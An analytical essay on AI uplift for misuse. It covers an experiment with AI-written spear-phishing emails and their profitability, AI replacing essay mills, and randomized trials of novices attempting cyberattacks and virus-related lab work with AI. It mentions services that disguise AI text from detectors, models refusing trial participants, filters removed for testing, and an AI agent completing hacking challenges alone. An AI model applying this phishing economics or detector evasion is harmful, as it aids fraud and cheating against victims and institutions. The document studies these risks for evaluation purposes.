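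Musser had to assume what share of outputs would be usable. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this for phishing in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Spear phishing uses deceptive emails tailored to their targets, and the researchers counted an email as a success if the recipient clicked on the link.

The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The control group got an adapted spam email. The second group got an email written by human experts that invited them to apply for research projects. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and used it to compose and send a personal email, with no human help. The fourth group's emails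 came from the same tool, but two of the researchers could correct them before they were sent.

| Email | Share who clicked | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 12% | 3 of 26 |
| Human experts | 54% | 13 of 24 |
| AI alone | 54% | 14 of 26 |
| AI with a human in the loop | 56% | 14 of 25 |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the AI performed "on par" with the experts, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equally good. A standard 95 percent interval for the difference runs from the AI being about 28 points worse to about 27 points better. Narrowing that to 5 points either way would take roughly 760 people in each group. The experiment does show that the AI's emails worked much better than the spam, because a gap of 42 percentage points is too large to put down to chance even in groups this small.

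A larger sample would not fix the comparison's other weaknesses. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person, so the experiment did not test what an expert could do with the same research on every target. A formatting error also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72 percent of the people who received those emails clicked, which means that only 5 of the other 13 did.

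The click rates may not carry over to real attacks. Participants had agreed to receive emails and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which helped the tool find the right person. However, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up. Some of the rest may never have seen the email, in which case the click rates among people who saw it would be higher.

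The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on quality. When two of the researchers did the tool's job by hand for four targets, they spent about 34 minutes on each, including 23 minutes on research. The AI did the same job for about 4 cents. With a human checking and correcting the AI's work, each email took under three minutes.

To turn this into profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that each successful attack brings in $136. There were no credible figures for how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing: 0.6 percent, 2.35 percent and 7.9 percent. They then subtracted what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job, at either the average US wage of $34.55 an hour or a global average of $2.25. These are the results at the middle rate, 2.35 percent:

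| Email | Profit per hour, US wage | Profit per hour, global wage |
|---|---|---|
| Control | –$33.10 | –$0.80 |
| Human experts | –$31.10 | $1.20 |
| AI alone | $65.70 | $98.00 |
| AI with a human in the loop | $7.40 | $39.70 |

Human help makes the AI less profitable, because the extra clicks bring in less money than the person's time costs. Musser expected most propagandists to want a human reviewer, but for these emails, paying one already reduced profits with 2024 models.

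The AI's advantage over human experts depends on a questionable assumption. The calculation counts 30 minutes of the experts' time for every recipient, but they wrote one email and sent it to 24 people. Dividing the half hour among those 24 gives 75 seconds each, which raises the experts' profit at the global wage from $1.20 an hour to about $80, not far below the AI's $98. Heiding and colleagues note that one email will not suit a large and varied group. The AI's cost advantage is therefore greatest when every target needs a different message, and may be small when one good message works for everyone.

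Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool also takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, which costs $16,120. At the global wage, a phisher would need about 9,900 targets to recover that cost at the middle rate, 2,800 at the high rate and 46,000 at the low rate. The profit estimates are probably all too high, because the model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and potential victims may become more careful as such emails spread.

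### Falling prices and added harm

These estimates use AI prices from 2023 and 2024, and prices have fallen a long way since. For the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they found that this cost falls by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

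The exact rate of decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows with time, from 66 percent a quarter when models first reach a score to 32 percent two years later. They warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

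As models get cheaper, further price cuts have less effect on the cost of a usable output, because the other terms in the formula don't fall with them. In the essay example, the chatbot was already free, so the whole cost was the student's hour. For a phisher on a US wage, Heiding and colleagues' figures imply a cost of about $1.16 per click with AI alone, nearly all of it for the one minute of human time they allow per email. A model 13 times cheaper would reduce the cost per click by only about 6 percent. At the global wage, it would reduce it by about 42 percent, from 16 cents to 9. Further savings have to come mostly from models that need less supervision or fail less often. Cheaper models can help indirectly, by making it affordable to generate many drafts and have another model pick the best.

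Even a large fall in cost may not add any harm. If an agency with orders to post 10 million tweets uses AI to write them, it saves about $3 million on Musser's estimate. But if it posts no more than before and the posts are no more persuasive, the public is no worse off. The agency may spend the savings on more propaganda, and how much more it gets depends on its other costs. If running the accounts costs $1 per post, cutting the cost of writing from 44 cents to 1 cent lowers the total cost per post by only 30 percent.

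The harm AI adds is also not proportional to the money it saves, and to estimate it we need to know how many people the old price deterred. At the US wage and the lowest rate of payment per click, AI cuts a phisher's loss from about $34 an hour to $11, which is still no reason to give up an ordinary job. At the middle rate, it turns a loss of $31 an hour into a profit of $66, which gives people who would never have bothered with phishing a motive to start. Cheaper AI also helps their targets, since Heiding and colleagues estimate that a language model can screen 1,000 emails for $3 to $9.

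## Scale: how much AI cheating replaced hired writers and how much was new

To estimate how much cheating ChatGPT added, we need to separate students who switched to it from hired writers, friends and websites from those who would otherwise have done the work themselves.

### Substitution and new demand

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 50 buy essays before AI chatbots arrive. Afterwards, 10 of them still buy essays, 40 switch to AI, and another 160 students who had never bought an essay start using AI to write theirs. The number of students who don't write their own essays rises from 50 to 210. Of the 200 cases of AI misuse, 40 are substitution and 160 are new demand.

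Some of those 160 students may already have been cheating in other ways. Suppose that, before AI, 30 students handed in a friend's work and 70 copied from websites, and that most of them switch to AI as well:

| Source of the dishonest essay | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writer | 50 | 10 |
| Friend | 30 | 10 |
| Copied from a website | 70 | 20 |
| AI | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 240 |

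There are still 200 cases of AI misuse and the essay mills still lose 40 customers, but AI has now replaced 110 cases of cheating in total, so the net increase is only 90. The share of AI misuse that is new falls from 80 to 45 percent. The 80 percent figure measures what AI added on top of hired writing, while the 45 percent figure measures what it added to cheating overall, which is usually what a university wants to know.

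AI can't replace more hired writing than students were buying. If 200 students use AI and only 50 ever bought essays, at least 150 are not replacing a hired writer. Researchers can therefore use surveys from before 2022 to calculate a minimum for new demand, even though nobody knows what any particular student would have done without AI.

### How demand responds to price

In the simplest economic model, each student has a highest price they would pay for an essay. When the price falls, existing buyers stay, and they are joined by every student whose highest price lies between the old and new prices.

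*Contract cheating & the market in essays* (Rigby, Burton and colleagues, 2015) reports the small UK experiment in which half of the 90 students were willing to make at least one hypothetical purchase. The researchers recruited students at three universities two or three weeks before an essay was due on a real course. Each student looked at eight sets of three essays for that assignment. The essays cost between £25 and £100 and differed in guaranteed grade, the chance of getting caught (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100) and the penalty (zero for the course or repeating the year). For each set, students could also reject all three and hand in their own work, for which they had predicted a grade.

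Rigby and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that divided the students into two groups, one with almost no interest in buying as long as they expected to pass and one that would buy on the right terms. With the lower risk and the lighter penalty, a student in the second group who expected a first, the top grade, would pay about £93 for an essay of the same standard to avoid the work. A student in that group who expected a third, the lowest pass, would pay up to £277 for a first. With the higher risk and the heavier penalty, students in the model would not pay for any essay.

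The published coefficients also imply how demand changes with price. The table shows the chance that a risk-neutral student who speaks English as a first language and expects an upper second (the grade just below a first) would accept a single first-class essay.

| Price | Low risk, lighter penalty | High risk, heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 19% | 2% |
| £25 | 33% | 8% |
| Free | 42% | 13% |

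Making the essay free roughly doubles demand in the first column and multiplies it by six in the second. A price cut makes a bigger proportional difference where few students were already buying. But a free essay in the second column still attracts fewer students than a £100 essay in the first, so the risk of punishment can matter more than the price.

These percentages are too high to use as forecasts. The essays in the experiment came with a guaranteed grade, while real buyers often got poor work or nothing. Students may also have overstated their interest because they weren't spending money, or understated it because academics were running the session. The bottom row is an extrapolation, because no essay in the experiment cost less than £25.

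The doubling may still understate how much ChatGPT increased demand, because a chatbot also removes the wait, the search for an honest seller and the risk of blackmail. It may also reduce the shame. Rigby and colleagues mention experiments in which some people refuse to lie even when everybody would gain from the lie, and they suggest that students may find it harder to think well of themselves if they buy an essay than if they copy and paste. If using a chatbot feels more like copying and pasting, it may attract students who would not have bought an essay at any price.

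### What happened to the hired writers

In September 2026, Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur reported in the New York Times that Nairobi's essay-writing industry had shrunk to almost nothing. According to The Next Web's summary of their report, *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*, researchers had estimated that at least 40,000 people in the city were doing other people's homework for money at the industry's peak early this decade. Most of the remaining work is editing AI-written papers so that detection software won't flag them.

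The peak figure is rough. In KQED's *Before ChatGPT, There Were 'Shadow Scholars'*, an interview about a documentary on the writers, the sociologist Patricia Kingori says the number might double at the end of a semester. Teresios Bundi, one of the writers in the Times report, estimates that he wrote more than 2,500 essays in twelve years, or about 200 a year. If 40,000 people had matched him, they would have produced 8 million assignments a year, five times the 1.6 million implied by the 2014 estimate of the industry's revenue, so most of them presumably wrote much less.

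The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release. In 2023, a Kenyan writer called Collins told Rest of World, a technology news site, that he was getting 30 to 40 assignments, down from 50 to 70 a year earlier. His monthly income had fallen from $900–$1,200 to $500–$800. Wade Brian, a finance student who had done up to 60 assignments a month in 2022, got barely 10 in March 2023. An American writer with a doctorate told Business Insider that demand had "dropped considerably".

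Companies reported losing business at the same time. The owner of Killer Papers, an essay mill, says sales began falling in March 2023 and April's revenue was down 28 percent, according to *The Absurd Herohood of Professional Cheaters*, an issue of The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter on academic misconduct. Chegg, which sells homework answers by subscription, also noticed a surge of student interest in ChatGPT in March. When it said in May that this was hurting its business, its shares fell by almost half in a day (Fortune, 2023). Because these companies sold different services, the shared timing makes AI a more likely cause than a bad season for any one of them.

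A change in the law is a less likely explanation. In 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, England made it a crime to sell essays to students. But Carrigan, in *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?*, quotes a BBC report that the authorities had no record of any case under the law reaching a first court hearing.

The collapse in writers' work overstates the fall in the number of students who pay for essays. Collins had started using ChatGPT for material he used to buy from other freelancers, so the same order now employed fewer people. Competition had also increased, which would have left each writer with fewer orders even if students had kept buying as before. A Facebook group for essay writers grew from about 60,000 members in 2020 to roughly three times as many three years later, according to the documentary's director, Eloise King.

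Some sellers recovered by working with AI. Killer Papers' owner says that revenue from June to late August 2023 was almost 35 percent higher than a year earlier, partly because customers wanted AI drafts edited or expanded. The owner is anonymous and has an interest in making the business look healthy, but Kingori also describes writers who charge to "humanize" AI text, and one writer, who drafts with AI and rewrites by hand, told the Times that business was as good as ever. A student who pays someone to disguise a chatbot's essay has used both AI and a hired writer, so researchers who add up the two kinds of cheating without checking for overlap will count that student twice.

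### Traffic to essay mills

Web traffic might show what customers did. Joseph Thibault, who built a database of English-language essay-mill sites, has found that their traffic has declined significantly but that the industry has survived, according to Carrigan. Traffic to services that offer students AI writing or humanizing has jumped. Thibault has a commercial interest in the subject because he also runs Cursive, which sells software for verifying who wrote an assignment.

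Spanish data show a similar decline. *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, by Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues, tracked 44 sites and found that visits from unpaid search results surged during the pandemic and declined from 2023. But *Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025), an analysis of 63 sites, reports a significant increase that was strongest between 2021 and 2023. Both findings can be true if traffic peaked around the start of 2023. Part of the later fall may be a return to normal after the pandemic.

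Traffic is also a poor measure of sales. As people turn to chatbots, they make fewer ordinary web searches, and small websites that depend on search lose visitors, according to London Business School's *How GenAI is changing the way consumers behave online*. Search brought in 53 percent of the visits to the 63 Spanish sites, so they could have lost traffic even if as many students as before wanted to buy.

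None of these sources measures how many essays students stopped buying, but together they make it likely that most customers for cheap, ordinary essays have switched to AI. Lancaster predicted this in Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’* (2023), where he expected run-of-the-mill essays to lose their market and sellers to need something special to offer.

AI has replaced some copying too. Chegg's market value fell from $14.7 billion in 2021 to just over $100 million in April 2026, according to TechStory. Many subscribers used Chegg to study, and its value in 2021 reflected the pandemic, so the fall doesn't measure cheating. But students who once copied answers from such sites can now get them from a chatbot, and they would all look like new cheats if the baseline included only bought essays.

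### What students say they do with AI

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank, has surveyed undergraduates about AI three times. In its *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, 94 percent of 1,054 full-time students used generative AI to help with assessed work. Twelve percent put AI-generated text directly into that work, compared with 8 percent a year earlier and only 3 percent in 2024.

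The 94 percent figure is almost useless as a measure of cheating. The most common uses were getting explanations of concepts (61 percent) and summaries of articles (49 percent), according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. HEPI also points out that universities encourage or require many students to use AI in assessments. The 12 percent figure is closer to what universities mean by cheating, but it may include students who had permission.

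It also leaves out students who would count as cheats at many universities. A quarter of students generated text and edited it before submitting it. Some of them are probably also in the 12 percent, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Small differences in what a survey counts can affect its results more than a year of real change does. Freeman (2025), summarizing HEPI's previous survey, put the share of students who had included AI-generated text directly in their work at 18 percent. The 2026 report gives 8 percent for the same year and 12 percent for the new survey. Perhaps the 18 percent includes text that students first ran through an editing tool. Comparing the old report's 18 percent with the new report's 12 percent would wrongly suggest that cheating had fallen by a third.

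The trend from 3 to 12 percent is better evidence, since it comes from a single report. But universities were changing their rules over the same period, so part of the rise may be use that universities had started to allow. Times Higher Education's *‘Near universal’ student AI use leading to ‘polarised views’* reports that the share of students who used AI to generate text for any purpose fell from 64 to 56 percent in the last year. Students seem to have become more willing to submit AI text even though fewer were generating it.

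### Whether cheating as a whole increased

HEPI's surveys began after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how many of the students who submit AI text were already cheating. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) comes closer to showing this because it compares surveys of students at three US high schools from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cheating overall remained relatively stable, although some kinds changed.

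The study covered more than 1,900 students, 11 percent of whom had used AI to write papers, according to 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site that republished an account by one of the researchers. In much larger samples from 2024 and 2025, 15 percent had. If a tenth of students start having AI write their papers and the total amount of cheating doesn't change, the obvious explanation is that AI replaced other ways of cheating. The education magazine Kappan reaches the same conclusion, describing AI as a new method for an old practice rather than the start of a surge in cheating.

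However, the share of students who cheat could not have risen much, because it was already high. Kappan cites earlier research in which more than 80 percent of high school students cheated in some way. Most of this was presumably minor, and a student who used to copy a friend's homework and now has a chatbot write every paper counts as a cheat in both years. These surveys can therefore show that few honest students became cheats, but not whether the amount or seriousness of cheating stayed the same. Data from three schools in the first months of ChatGPT is also weak evidence about universities in 2026.

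Surveys about other people's cheating give a more alarming picture. In a Pew survey of 1,458 US teenagers, nearly 60 percent said students at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often (Small 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*). School staff often say they believe cheating has increased, according to Challenge Success (2026), an organization that surveys high schools. But many students can notice the same few cheats, so the share who report cheating at their school can be much larger than the share who cheat, even if teenagers may know a lot about their friends' habits. These surveys also don't show what the cheats were doing before AI.

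In the Pew survey, 10 percent of teenagers said they relied on chatbots for most or all of their own schoolwork. Some of this use will be within the rules. KQED reports that most essay mill customers did the bulk of a semester's work themselves and hired a writer as a last resort. The two populations differ, but the comparison suggests that AI may have increased the number of dishonest assignments per student more than the number of dishonest students. A survey that measures only whether students cheat would miss such an increase.

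### Misconduct records

Universities' misconduct records don't depend on students answering surveys honestly, but they only include students who get caught. Academic Jobs, a careers site, says UK universities had nearly 7,000 proven cases of cheating in 2023–24, three times as many as the year before. It doesn't break the cases down by type.

This figure can't be the total for all kinds of cheating, because Rigby and colleagues cite more than 17,000 recorded cases in 2009–10. It probably covers only cases involving AI. If so, a tripling is unsurprising, because ChatGPT was available for only part of the previous academic year and universities were still learning to look for it. To tell whether AI cheating added to older kinds or replaced them, we would need to know whether recorded plagiarism and contract cheating fell at the same time. Even then, a fall in recorded plagiarism might only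 mean that staff had stopped noticing it.

### What happened to grades

If students hand in AI work that is better than their own, grades should rise in courses that rely on take-home assignments. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, looked for this effect in the records of 138,386 students at a public university in the US Midwest. They used a language model to work out from each syllabus what share of the grade came from work that students do unobserved, such as homework, papers and open-book exams. They then compared how grades changed after ChatGPT's release in courses with more of this work and courses with less. For example, if grades rose by 0.3 points in take-home courses and 0.2 in courses with supervised exams, they would attribute the 0.1-point difference to AI.

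The pandemic complicates this comparison, because grades in courses with more take-home work may already have been changing differently between 2020 and 2022. Nobody knows how much of that difference would have lasted without AI, so Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculated the effect of AI twice, assuming first that the pandemic's effect disappeared and then that it persisted in full. They found no detectable effect on grades under the first assumption and a small rise under the second. In both cases, they could rule out an average effect of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, which is less than half the step from a B- to a B.

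Two other studies also found that grades rose. Using records for about 36,000 students at an Israeli university, Hausman and colleagues estimated that AI raised grades by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses graded mostly on take-home work. Chirikov compared courses at a Texas university made up entirely of writing and coding tasks with courses that had none, and found a rise of 0.12 points on the four-point scale. These effects are mostly not statistically distinguishable from the Midwestern ones. The studies differ more in interpretation. Hausman and colleagues and Chirikov both concluded that AI was doing students' work for them.

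We can't tell from these effects how many students cheat. The average rise in grades is roughly the share of students who newly use AI multiplied by how much each of them gains. If each gains a full letter grade, a limit of 0.11 means that at most 11 percent of students newly use AI throughout a course. If each gains only 0.3 points, the share could be more than a third. If students use AI to get the same grades with less work, any number could be cheating without affecting grades. Permitted uses of AI can also raise grades, and instructors can hide a rise by marking more strictly.

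Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also checked whether pre-college test scores had become worse at predicting students' college grades. If weaker students were using AI to catch up with stronger ones, this link should have weakened in courses with more take-home work, but there was no detectable change. This is some evidence against large numbers of weak students suddenly getting top grades, but it doesn't rule out widespread cheating by students of all abilities. Instructors had also been moving back towards supervised assessment since the pandemic, which may have prevented some of the cheating that AI would otherwise have caused.

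### A range for new demand

HEPI's latest figure means that 120 in every 1,000 UK undergraduates put AI text directly into assessed work. Suppose for now that all of this broke the rules, and that everyone who would once have paid for an essay has switched to AI. Subtracting the earlier estimates of how many students paid then gives the least new demand that is consistent with each:

| Estimate of paying students before AI | Paying students per 1,000 | New AI misuse per 1,000 | New share |
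|---|---|---|---|
| Bretag and colleagues | 3 | 117 | 98% |
| Newton's historic average | 35 | 85 | 71% |
| Curtis and colleagues | 79 | 41 | 34% |

The bottom row is misleadingly low because Curtis and colleagues corrected for students who hide their cheating and HEPI did not. The incentive to tell the truth raised admissions of submitting paid work by a factor of 2.46. If we multiply HEPI's 120 by the same factor, we get about 295 per 1,000, of which at least 216, or 73 percent, are new. When we treat the AI and hired-writer figures alike, the new share is at least 70 percent with either estimate.

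The rate in Newton's samples from 2014 on, 157 per 1,000, is high enough that all of the AI misuse could have replaced hired writers. But most of the samples with high rates came from countries very unlike the UK, so that rate is a weak reason to lower the range.

Whether universities permitted the AI use makes more difference. If they had allowed half of the AI text that students reported, only 60 cases per 1,000 would be misuse. With Newton's historic average, as few as 25 of those, or 42 percent, would be new. A reasonable estimate is therefore that between about 40 percent and nearly all of AI misuse is new, rather than a replacement for hired writers. The upper half of that range is more likely, because most surveys of paid work asked whether students had ever done it, and not all of those students will have switched to AI.

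New demand could be much smaller when measured against cheating of every kind. Bretag and colleagues found that 22 students per 1,000 had obtained an assignment to submit, whether or not they had paid for it. If only those students count as the baseline, 98 of the 120 cases are new, or about 80 percent. But if universities resemble the three high schools, AI has mostly replaced copying and other cheating, and there may be almost no new cheats. The evidence supports a range from roughly zero to 80 percent for the number of students who cheat. No study has measured how many more dishonest essays they submit.

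### Limits on scale other than production

An essay has a guaranteed reader because the university pays someone to mark it. The number of essays AI can add is also limited, because no student needs more than the course requires. Other kinds of misuse may have no such limit, but reaching an audience or a victim is harder.

A post in an influence operation has no effect unless somebody sees it. Suppose a campaign uses AI to go from 1,000 posts a day to 10,000. If it publishes them from the same accounts, mostly to the same followers, the number of people it reaches might rise only from 100,000 to 150,000, and many of the extra posts would go to people who had already ignored the earlier ones. To reach more people, the campaign needs more followers, or more accounts that the platform doesn't remove. As Musser noted, running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts.

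AI may also help with this, for example by keeping up conversations that win followers for a fake account. Its contribution should then be measured by how many more people the operation reaches or persuades, not by the number of posts AI wrote.

Phishers can reach people more easily, because anyone can email a stranger. But spam filters block some messages, and a criminal who has stolen a password still has to turn it into money. If a gang can launder the proceeds of only ten thefts a week, sending a million more emails won't increase its income until it finds more people to move the money.

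## Skill: what AI lets people do that they could neither do nor hire out

A student who can't write an essay on macroeconomics could always pay someone to write a passable one. Hiring removes the need for a skill, but the buyer needs money and has to find someone willing to do the work, trust them to deliver and keep quiet, and judge whether the result is good enough to use.

A chatbot costs almost nothing, is easy to find and carries no risk of blackmail by a ghostwriter. It helps less with judging the result. Someone who can't tell a good essay from a bad one has the same problem with a ghostwriter, but a competent ghostwriter checks the work before sending it. A chatbot's mistakes can read as smoothly as the rest of its answer. How much AI lowers the skill people need depends on which of these obstacles was stopping them before.

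### Three kinds of human market

Students could already buy essays on an open market, so lack of skill stopped hardly anyone who was willing to pay. The objection that people could have hired someone is strong on skill, because AI gives students no ability that wasn't already for sale. AI adds to misuse here by lowering costs, which attracts students who would never have paid.

Criminals run a restricted market in hacking for each other. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how it grew. In the 1980s, a few skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. Beginners ("skids") later used other people's tools without understanding them. The tools were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers run them, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to offer the whole thing as a service. A customer can now pay someone to knock a website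 offline, or rent a network of hijacked computers. Old attack scripts circulate for free once they have lost most of their value.

An unskilled person could therefore do a good deal of damage before AI. But criminal sellers mostly offer standard services, and someone who wants to break into a particular well-defended company needs a specialist. Buyers also have nobody to complain to if a seller cheats them. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams on the forums in 2026, many by people pretending to resell access to the AI model Claude. The objection is strong for attacks that sellers routinely offer and weaker for everything else.

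Weapons that could kill large numbers of people have almost no market. Few people have the skills to make one, and most of them would refuse at any price or report the request. A buyer couldn't read reviews, place a small trial order or easily test the product. A group that wants such a weapon has to recruit a specialist who shares its aims or train its own members, and money does little to replace either. If AI could supply the missing skill, it would provide something the group could hardly have hired anyone to do, so the objection that people could already be hired is weak here. AI may still add little, because it may not be good enough or the group may lack something else.

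We can express the difference between these markets as a formula. Let *p*(AI) be the chance that an unskilled person succeeds with AI, *p*(alone) the chance with neither AI nor hired help, *p*(hire) the chance with a hired person, and *h* the share of people who would have hired someone. If everyone switches to AI, then:

*uplift = p(AI) − [h × p(hire) + (1 − h) × p(alone)]*

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 percent of people succeed alone, 25 percent with AI and 40 percent with a hired professional. If nobody can hire help, AI adds 20 percentage points. If half of the people would have hired someone, the baseline is 22.5 percent and AI adds only 2.5 points. An experiment that compares people who have AI with people working alone would find 20 points in both cases. That figure is right when *h*, the share of people who would have hired someone, is close to zero, as it is for mass-casualty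 weapons. When people can hire someone better than themselves, it is too high by *h* × (*p*(hire) − *p*(alone)).

### How an experiment measures uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues, who proposed measuring uplift as a ratio, recommend comparing at least three conditions: people without AI, the AI without people, and the two together. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or only passed on what the model produced.

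Researchers should assign people to these conditions at random. If participants could choose, the most enthusiastic might all pick AI, and the effect of their enthusiasm would be mistaken for an effect of AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, but later events can still distort the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in different groups may share what they learn, that some participants may not use the AI as instructed, and that a company may update the model during the study.

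The participants should also resemble the people who might do harm, but in practice they are often students. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes an earlier and much smaller study, assumes that most such research will recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and already know something about AI. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that studies of ordinary work look at the average user, while safety depends more on what a determined bad actor could do. They suggest varying participants' training and extra tools, because a novice's results from a first afternoon with a chatbot may be a poor predictor of what the same person could do after six months.

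Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the control group the resources people typically have, such as search engines and documentation. Read literally, this would include a hired hacker wherever people can typically hire one, but their examples are all tools. Some developers instead limit the control group to the resources available at a certain date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources", which is meant to exclude AI.

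Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit crimes, so they use safe tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on a safe task predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about the dangerous task.

They also want larger trials, because missing a real effect is worse here than a false alarm, the usual worry in research. They say a trial should have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold gain. If it finds no significant difference, researchers should check whether the data rule out an effect of that size before calling the model safe. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. The largest with a stated size had 100 participants, and the reported ratios ranged from 0.94, a slight loss, to 2.5.

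### Novices attempting cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 participants, who ranged from novices to technical people. Half had access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps leading to a complete break-in.

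In the trial, AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This suggests that AI helps beginners most, but the evidence is weak because each half of the trial had fewer than 80 people, and dividing them by skill makes the groups even smaller. If 40 novices in each half had tried the easiest attack, the margin of error on the 18 points could easily be 20 points either way.

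Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seems to have helped people more by giving them basic skills, or the motivation to continue, than by helping at every step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40 percent of that group needed three or more follow-up questions.

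In its summary of the study, RAND says that the control groups had no AI but doesn't mention help from other people. If participants worked alone, as they usually do in such tests, the 18 points are the difference between novices with AI and novices with neither AI nor an accomplice. That figure overstates what AI adds for the many real novices who could buy a ready-made attack. It is a better estimate for people who lack the money or contacts to buy one, or whose target no seller offers to attack.

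The result was out of date within a month. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models work on a computer themselves instead of advising a person. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real knowledge of hacking into their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

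This test used AI without people, but it also shows what a novice could do by installing the program and typing a request. In the earlier trial, almost none of the participants completed the harder attacks in the eight hours they had. On those attacks, the uplift over an unaided novice has risen from roughly zero to nearly 100 percentage points. A hired hacker could presumably have completed them too, but would probably have charged more than $20.

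The challenges were easier than real attacks in two ways. They were "capture the flag" exercises, in which players prove they have broken in by finding a hidden piece of text, so even a novice can tell whether the AI has succeeded. They also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be helping defenders, which such exercises can't measure.

Models have also improved at attacking larger simulated networks. UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) tested them on a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. With the same computing budget, models completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. The best run completed 22. Spending ten times as much on computing improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no technical ability from the person running the model, so money can replace skill here too, as it does when someone hires a professional.

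### Novices in a biology laboratory

Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of AI help in a physical laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that together stood in for the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

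The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. The table also shows the task on which AI seemed to help most. The p-value is the chance of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
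| Growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The first row shows no benefit, but the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few successes. The 95 percent interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At least for novices using mid-2025 models, the result does count against a fivefold gain, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to matter.

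Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. These results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but they are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing the main results.

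One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching and can't easily get from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

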